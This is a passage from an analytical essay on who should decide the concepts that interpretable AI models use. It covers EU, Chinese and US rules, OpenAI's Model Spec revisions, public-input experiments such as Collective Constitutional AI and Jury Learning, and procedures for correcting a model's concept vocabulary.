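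The EU has chosen to allow some measurement under strict conditions. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The European Union's 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other developers and to the organisations that use their systems. They may use the data only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
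2. Technical measures protect the data and limit its reuse.
3. Only authorised people have access.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
6. It records why it needed the data.

The amendment cites bias in tools for deciding on permits and licences as one reason for the wider permission. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data-protection bodies advised in January 2026 that the processing this allows should remain strictly necessary, and the final text uses the words "strictly necessary".

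These conditions suit a one-off test better than a concept model. A bank could check its approvals by ethnicity and then delete the records. But if it trained a permanent concept for ethnicity, the model would keep what it had learned from the records after they were deleted, and Article 4a does not specify how the duty to delete applies to that. The ban on sharing could also make it hard for an independent researcher to repeat the bank's test. The article does not require organisations outside the high-risk rules to look for bias.

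The Commission accepts a similar exception to the biometric ban. Developers may label lawfully acquired faces by a protected trait to make sure a dataset represents every group, because a system trained on unbalanced data may discriminate.

The US government has moved towards less measurement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. The order's stated reason was that these rules push businesses to consider race to avoid being sued. That is a real drawback of the rules, but without them it is much harder to challenge a model that discriminates through proxies, because it can do so without anyone at the bank intending it.

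### China's 31 risks

China has gone further than the EU or the United States in writing a list of its own. The main text is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters built on TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document known as TC260-003 that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. The standard names 31 risks in five groups:

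| Group | Risks | Examples | Test questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting pornography | At least 50 | At least 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | At least 50 | At least 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Revealing trade secrets | At least 20 | No minimum |
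| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | At least 20 | No minimum |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, unhelpful answers | At least 20 | No minimum |

A company that offers a chatbot should first reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of a sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, which mainly means the first 29 risks. It then writes at least 2,000 test questions and tests the model on a random sample of at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, both when people check them and when software does.

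The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all sensitive topics.

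The company still makes many of the choices. The standard requires 2,000 questions and 10,000 keywords in total, but the minimums for individual risks add up to only 1,130 and 2,500, so the company decides how to use the rest. Because the 90% pass requirement applies to the whole sample, 100 of 1,000 answers may fail, even if every failure involves discrimination by age. Four of the 31 risks are catch-all categories. One is "other types of discriminatory content", for which the company has to come up with at least 50 questions.

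The drafters said they wanted to set a safety baseline for a technology that had brought many new risks. Much of the list resembles company hazard taxonomies, but its first group puts political offences beside violence and pornography. Somebody has to decide what harms "the national image", and a chatbot that accurately described an official scandal might fail that test. The drafting bodies included universities, government institutes, a police research institute, and companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, but no organisation that represents users.

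The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because it supports the registration process for AI services that can influence public opinion. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely.

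### Official definitions in the United States

The US government uses its buying power to influence how language models are built. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

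The order identifies diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models, and defines it to include incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes. Supporters can fairly answer complaints of censorship by pointing out that a government may specify what it buys, and that the order does not regulate what companies sell to others. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the order would push companies to abandon efforts to make their models less biased. A test that singles out one side's concepts is also hard to call neutral.

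In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must write the order's principles into contracts and obtain basic documents about each model. They can also ask for more detail about how the model was trained and evaluated.

A legible-by-design model could be at a disadvantage under such a rule because its concept vocabulary might include an entry named "unconscious bias". An ordinary language model can explain the idea without having such an entry. The entry alone should not break the rule, since the order concerns outputs and recognising that a passage discusses an idea is different from endorsing it, but a cautious vendor might still delete the entry.

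Other federal texts define categories directly. An order from January 2025 defines sex as an immutable biological classification as male or female, based on which reproductive cells a person's sex produces. It requires agencies to offer only those two options on forms that ask for sex, and bars them from asking about gender identity. Its stated purposes include protecting women's single-sex spaces. Critics object that it makes no provision for intersex people and removes data about transgender people. In an ontology, the order would amount to two rules that some hospital patients do not fit: everyone is male or female, and nobody is both.

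Federal statistics on race follow a standard that the budget office revised in March 2024. The standard describes its categories as social and political, not biological. The revision combined two questions into one that allows several answers, and added "Middle Eastern or North African", a group that agencies had previously counted as white. Agencies had five years to switch, but the Trump administration began reviewing the revision in 2025.

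A definition like this can affect whether discrimination is visible. Suppose a bank approves 80% of 900 applicants of European descent and 50% of 100 applicants of Middle Eastern descent. The old categories counted both groups as white, so an auditor would see a 77% approval rate for white applicants but not the gap of 30 percentage points that appears under the new categories.

### Who has to be told which concepts a model uses?

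Several laws require a developer or a lender to explain something about a system:

| Rule | Who receives the information | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Authorities and certifying bodies | The system's general logic, its main classification choices and the reasons for key design choices |
| GDPR | People subject to certain automated decisions | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
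| US credit law | Applicants whom a lender refuses | The specific main reasons |
| US federal procurement | Agencies that buy a language model | Documents about the model |
| Chinese standard | Users | A summary of the models and algorithms |
| California's training-data law | The public | A summary of the training data, including the types of label in it |

None of these rules requires a developer to publish or justify the list of concepts a model uses internally. The EU's rule comes closest, because the "main classification choices" that developers must document could well include a loan model's list of concepts. But this duty does not apply to such models until December 2027, and the documents go to officials. Under the EU's amendment, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain them through the supervising authority when their work requires it, but loan applicants cannot.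 Smaller companies may provide the information in a simplified form.

American credit law requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant which factors actually led to the refusal. This is easy if the model scores "stable income" and hard if it relies on a concept identified only as number 74,213. But the lender only has to explain the factors it used. If its model has no concept for savings clubs, a club member would learn that their income was judged unstable, but not that the model lacked that concept.

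The Chinese standard and California's law both call for public disclosure, but only of summaries. California's law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of generative AI. A company with a vocabulary like Steerling-8B's could probably comply with it by stating that its labels cover content, tone, demographic references and alignment, without naming any of the 38 demographic labels.

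## Who should decide on a model's concepts, and how?

The law rules out a few concepts and leaves most of the choice to developers, but other people also have a claim to a say in it. Subject experts know more than developers about what the concepts refer to, and the people whom a concept describes are affected by the results. The organisations that use a model know what they need it for, and governments can make everyone comply.

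### The company that builds the model

A developer has the data and the staff to act quickly, and usually gets the blame if something goes wrong. If a concept called "hate speech" misses most hate speech in Hindi, the developer can relabel the examples and fix the concept in the next version. The Library of Congress, which had to deal with librarians and politicians, took seven years to replace one heading.

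OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is a recent example of a developer deciding. The Spec sorts behaviour into categories, but it isn't a concept vocabulary because it doesn't define the quantities a model computes with. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* describes an earlier version with headings such as "Chain of command" and "Seek the truth together". In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement where their instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under the new version OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the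 boundaries, companies that build on its models choose within those boundaries, and users choose within what remains.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old text with the new and finds that OpenAI also changed its list of risks. The old list had misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new one combines the first two as failures that originate with the model, and lists manipulation by third parties separately from harmful instructions given by users or developers. Mowshowitz would have kept four categories, with misaligned goals and execution errors still separate. The merger could matter to anyone who counts failures, because a model that pursues the wrong goal needs a different remedy from one that makes a mistake while pursuing the right goal.

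OpenAI also dropped the "Love humanity" and "Be curious" sections, and described this as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Whoever is right, classifying those sections as style made them easier to remove.

OpenAI is uneasy about having this much influence. Its *our approach to the model spec* explains that if models obeyed only the instructions the company thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But a company that tells a model to minimise harm still has to decide what counts as harm. OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, but it is free to ignore the answers.

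The main objection to leaving the choice with developers is that a careful company can change its mind or be sold, and the public has no vote on either. Blackwell recounts that after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he halved its workforce, cut nearly a third of the team responsible for users' safety, and let more than 6,000 banned users return. In the following weeks, the average proportion of hate speech on the platform quadrupled.

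### Experts and the people a concept describes

Experts have the best claim to choose a concept when careful study can establish whether it is accurate. Radiologists can explain why a bone spur matters and check whether a model has found one. Few patients could do either, and a vote among patients wouldn't make the concept more accurate.

However, experts learn from the cases that reach them. American psychiatrists formed their view of homosexuality from people who had come for treatment. Bank analysts have a similar problem, because they learn whether a borrower repays only if the bank grants the loan. If a bank has always refused members of savings clubs, its records contain no evidence that they repay, and its most experienced analyst may believe that membership is irrelevant.

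Club members could have told the bank what it was missing. In political philosophy, the all-affected principle is the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. It suits decisions about concepts, since the people described often know things that the describers don't. But Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that the principle is hard to apply, because somebody has to choose the group before it decides anything, and who is affected depends on what it decides. Applied strictly to a general language model, the principle would give almost everyone a say on 33,000 concepts. Some philosophers therefore propose giving people influence in proportion to their stake. Under that rule, club members would have a large say over "savings club" and very little over "planetary moons".

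In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance turned a similar idea into working rules, the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Its members were responding to earlier principles for open science, which encourage researchers to make data easy to find and reuse but barely address who gains from it. Authority to control includes a people's right to determine how data represents and identifies them. For a concept vocabulary, this authority would cover the names and boundaries of the concepts as well as access to the training text.

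Library classification is one example of what this can change. The Library of Congress Classification puts most books about Indigenous peoples under the history of the Americas and lists many of the peoples alphabetically. In the 1970s Brian Deer, a Mohawk librarian from Kahnawà:ke in Canada, devised a scheme that placed neighbouring peoples near one another. Several Canadian libraries have since adapted it for the nations they serve. A vocabulary based on Deer's scheme would contain mostly the same peoples but relate them differently.

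A community rarely has one opinion, though, and its representatives may not be typical. In 2020 the Pew Research Center found that only about 3% of Hispanic adults in the United States called themselves "Latinx", a gender-neutral term that many activists and universities had adopted. A developer who consulted only activists might have chosen a name that most of the people it described didn't use. But following the majority would have overlooked those who preferred the term because the alternatives left them out. The CARE principles work best for peoples that already have institutions to speak for them. Users of a dialect or members of informal savings clubs may lack such institutions.

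### Deployers, standards bodies and governments

Letting deployers choose a model's concepts tends to produce vocabularies that fit their purpose. A hospital, for example, knows more about its patients and its work than the developer does. It may need to separate two kinds of diabetes that a general vocabulary combines, or have no use for a concept about marketing.

But the purpose is the deployer's, and a bank may be content with a concept that leads it to reject reliable borrowers as long as it avoids defaults. Words also lose their shared meaning if every deployer defines them separately. Suppose one bank counts an income as stable after six months in a job and another after two years. Both could report that 70% of their applicants have a stable income, and a regulator could not tell from those figures whose applicants were better off.

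A government or a standards body can impose one definition on both banks. Voters can remove an elected government, which gives its choices a legitimacy that a company's lack, and courts can enforce those choices. But governments can use the same powers to censor, as with China's official category for harming the national image. Standards bodies are further from party politics, but their committees take time and money to attend, so large companies can take part more easily than tenants' groups or patients, and can help write the definitions they will have to meet. National rules also have limited reach. Blackwell describes regulators struggling with platforms that operate across borders and face a patchwork of local laws.

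### What happened when researchers asked the public

Since each candidate has a serious weakness, several research teams have tried to share the decision. The best-known experiment used constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges possible answers against a written list of principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced the list written by the company Anthropic with one from the public. They recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals.

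Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each statement s then received the score

score(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s).

Suppose 90% of group A and 30% of group B agree with a statement, and group A is twice as large as group B. Overall support is 70%, but the statement scores only 0.27. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have been included.

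Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from Anthropic and one from the public. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public put more stress on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and did about equally well at language and mathematics. But its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like the opinions of every American political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion.

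The researchers still shaped the list. They wrote 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own principles. After moderation, 275 statements remained to vote on. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to do so. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded each as an instruction to choose one response over another. They let the model decide what to do when two principles conflicted. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

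*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI, but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly answers this objection, because a large minority can block a statement, though a small one can't. For example, twenty savings-club members among a thousand participants would probably not have formed their own voting group.

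In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) raised a different objection, that two people who vote for the same principle may mean different things by it, and that a principle such as "The AI should be fun" gives a model little guidance. They asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should answer one of three difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in that situation, then described the underlying value on a card that the participant could edit.

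Participants next read short stories about someone moving from one value to another, then judged whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D also gains from the support A received.

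This ranking can bring out experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion. It rose towards the top as more people took part, whereas a count of direct votes would have moved it down slightly. About 89% of participants felt well represented. But GPT-4 wrote the stories under instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so readers may have been responding partly to good writing. The team also did not train a model on the graph.

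*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets people choose whose judgement a classifier follows. Classifiers usually learn from majority votes, although on average more than a third of annotators disagree when a comment is labelled toxic. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. Whoever runs the classifier then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly among four racial groups. Software repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their votes and combines the results. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

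Eighteen moderators of online communities specified juries this way. Compared with the dataset's default juries, theirs had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. But the jurors never saw the new comments and had no say in how a moderator used their predicted votes. The method makes the choice of judges explicit but leaves it to the deployer.

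Companies have since consulted people in simpler ways. In 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of more than a thousand people and changed some passages where the two differed. Both this exercise and the 2026 study of values in four Asian countries included people outside the United States, but participants were mostly responding to an existing text or list.

### Who has let people set the categories?

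Most of these experiments asked people about rules or values, but not about categories. One starting statement in the constitutional experiment was that the AI should not say racist or sexist things. Participants could vote for it but could not settle whether a reclaimed slur counts as racist. In the jury experiment, every juror's predicted vote was on the same question about toxicity, so a juror who thought "toxic" wrongly combined rudeness and hatred couldn't separate the two.

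Klingefjord and colleagues went further with the moral graph by letting participants divide a broad concept. People who began with the word "honesty" could end up with quite different cards, one about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, another about avoiding misunderstanding, and a third about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. However, GPT-4 drafted the wording and the team merged duplicates.

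In two projects described earlier, people supplied categories more directly. Native speakers nominated everyday concepts to improve on ImageNet's, and annotators' explanations led to new categories in the test of cultural appropriateness in Asia.

WeBuildAI, a project that Gordon and colleagues describe, comes closest to a loan model. It helped a charity decide where to send donated food. People with a stake in the decision each built a model of their own beliefs about it, and a larger algorithm gave each model one vote. The researchers drew up the factors, such as travel time and local poverty, after talking to the people involved. A bank could likewise talk to applicants before choosing its concepts. Building a personal model is feasible with seven or eight factors, but not with 33,000.

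### Can anyone improve a concept on purpose?

All these proposals assume that people can deliberately improve a concept. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering. In 2000, Sally Haslanger proposed asking what people ought to mean by a word, given a legitimate purpose, instead of what they already mean. To fight injustice, she defined a woman, roughly, as someone society subordinates because people believe she has female bodily features. Katharine Jenkins objected in 2016 that this definition excludes some trans women, whom a feminist account should include. Both philosophers wanted to reduce injustice, but agreeing on that purpose wasn't enough to settle the definition.

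The fruit picker from the loan example, who earns a year's income in five months, is a simpler case. If the bank wants to predict repayment, it should probably call an income stable when the yearly total varies little, rather than when a wage arrives every month. The picker may care more about repayments due in summer, and for that the bank would need a separate concept for when income arrives.

Herman Cappelen is more doubtful. In *Fixing Language* (2018) he argues that a word's meaning depends on its history, how experts use it and facts about the world, and that nobody understands or controls these influences well enough to change a meaning reliably. He still thinks people should keep trying. Such attempts sometimes succeed. In 2006 a few hundred astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and it soon appeared in textbooks, though many people still call Pluto a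 planet.

Developers have more control over a model than Cappelen thinks anyone has over a language. If they relabel the examples of "stable income" by yearly total and retrain the model, the concept inside it will change. But they can't control what clerks understand by the term. A clerk who still thinks of monthly wages might assume the picker's score is a mistake and "correct" it to absent. Users would need to learn the new definition, or the developer would need a new name, such as "steady yearly income". And if a language model applies the labels, it may partly follow ordinary usage and shift the concept back towards the old meaning.

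### One shared vocabulary or several?

If people can't agree on a concept, a developer could offer more than one version of it. Winograd's defence of shared bookkeeping is a reason to be careful about this, since strangers need common categories to deal with each other. But a task doesn't always have a single best set of concepts.

Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a way to find rival sets and offer them to an expert:

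1. Software generates a large number of concept models that fit the data.
2. It discards those that predict poorly.
3. From the rest, it picks a small selection whose concepts differ as much as possible.
4. The expert chooses a set, or keeps one concept and asks for others that would work with it.

They tried this on artificial data that seven combinations of three concepts could classify correctly. The best versions of the method found six of the seven among 20 proposals, while the worst found only one. They also tried it on real patients' vital signs, with five concepts they had defined themselves, such as an abnormal heart rate. The method found four and missed blood pressure. No doctors took part, so we don't know whether experts would find the proposals useful or agree on a choice.

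The artificial example shows that models with different vocabularies can sometimes be equally accurate, so a developer may be able to let others choose the vocabulary without hurting performance. The choice can still affect individuals. Suppose that two loan models with different concepts are each wrong about 10% of applicants. If they are wrong about different people, 20% of applicants would get a different answer depending on which vocabulary the bank adopted. The bank could send those cases to a person, who would at least have two readable reasons to compare.

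Several vocabularies can coexist more easily if someone can translate between them. Someone with figures for the Italian *blu* and *azzurro* can add them to get a figure for the English "blue", but can't recover the Italian figures from the English one, so it makes sense to record the finer distinction. Where boundaries cross, as they do between Berinmo and English colour words, figures can't be converted in either direction, and someone would have to go back to the original colours. As Shani points out, researchers have no common benchmark for comparing designs of this kind, so a group that prefers its own vocabulary can't yet easily prove that it works better.

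### Five procedures and their costs

Whoever chooses the concepts, other people need some way to find mistakes and have them put right.

| Procedure | Fault it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the list with reasons | Outsiders can't tell which concepts a model has or why | Writing the reasons, and some risk that people game the model |
| Appeals | A concept misdescribes somebody or ignores what matters about them | Staff to hear cases, and retraining if the concept is at fault |
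| Dated versions | A concept changes meaning without notice | Keeping old versions and repeating tests |
| Local additions | The list lacks something that one place or group needs | New labels and training, and results that are harder to compare |
| Regular inspection of the residual | The list has gaps that nobody has complained about | Sorting text by subject and community, and reading samples |

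Publishing Steerling-8B's whole list of concepts would take almost no work, but writing a reason for each of the 33,732 concepts would take one person about a year and a half, at five minutes each. The 126 or so labels for tone, demographic groups and alignment probably matter most to the people they describe, and spending an hour on each would take about three weeks. A bank might fear that applicants would game a published list. That is a real risk for concepts people can fake, but a smaller one for "heavy debt", which applicants can change only by paying off what they owe.

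Appeals reveal faults that no engineer would think to look for. A lender that refused 100,000 people a year and heard appeals from 2% of them, at an hour each, would need roughly one full-time employee. But an appeal normally corrects only one decision. Unless somebody also counts how often appellants mention savings clubs, the lender could grant thousands of exceptions and never add savings clubs to the model's concepts. Appeals also favour people with the time and confidence to complain.

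Publishing dated versions takes little effort, and it helped Mowshowitz find OpenAI's new list of risks. OpenAI dates each Spec and keeps a log of changes, so an outsider could compare the texts within days. For a trained model, a developer would also have to publish test results for each version, because a concept can keep its name and description while its labels change.

If organisations could add their own concepts, a bank in Accra could add "susu" without waiting for a committee in California. The bank could still compare its branches across countries on the shared concepts if they all kept those concepts unchanged. Whoever adds a concept would bear the cost, and small organisations may not have enough labelled examples. A developer could pay for additions that people in several places ask for.

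Inspecting the residual is the only one of the five procedures that doesn't require someone to notice a problem first. A high residual on a subject suggests that concepts are missing, but the list can be incomplete even when the residual is low. In the savings-club example, the missing information had leaked into the score for "stable income", so the residual would have shown no sign of the gap. Inspectors would also need to examine the discovered concepts and test for leakage.

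### Different deciders for different decisions

Different candidates could decide on different concepts. Doctors could choose the medical concepts, communities the concepts that describe them, and deployers the concepts specific to their work. The law would determine which concepts a bank may use, and the developer would choose the thousands that nobody else wants to argue about, such as "planetary moons".

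A serious objection is that sorting concepts into these groups is itself a choice of categories, and somebody has to make it. In the United States in 1952, for example, nearly everyone in authority would have classed homosexuality as a medical concept and left it to psychiatrists. Gay activists disputed that classification, but a rule that gave doctors the final word on medical concepts would have decided the dispute against them from the start.

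It helps to split the decisions about each concept among different groups. For "obesity", doctors are best placed to say which body measurements predict illness, patients know more about how the name affects them, and a regulator can decide whether an insurer may use the concept at all. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes a similar division for language models, in which the public states its objectives and experts work out rules to achieve them. Psychiatrists' expertise would not have settled whether homosexuality belonged on a list of disorders if gay people had had a recognised say in the decision.

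This doesn't fully answer the objection, because somebody still has to decide who counts as affected and which decision a dispute is about. A psychiatrist in 1952 could have said that patients were too ill to judge. Any division of authority involves such choices, but people can correct a bad one if they can take a dispute to somebody other than the group that benefits from it. Meta's Oversight Board has some of this independence, but Meta could change its hate speech policy without asking the Board first. The people a concept describes would therefore need the right to demand a review themselves before a change to it takes effect.
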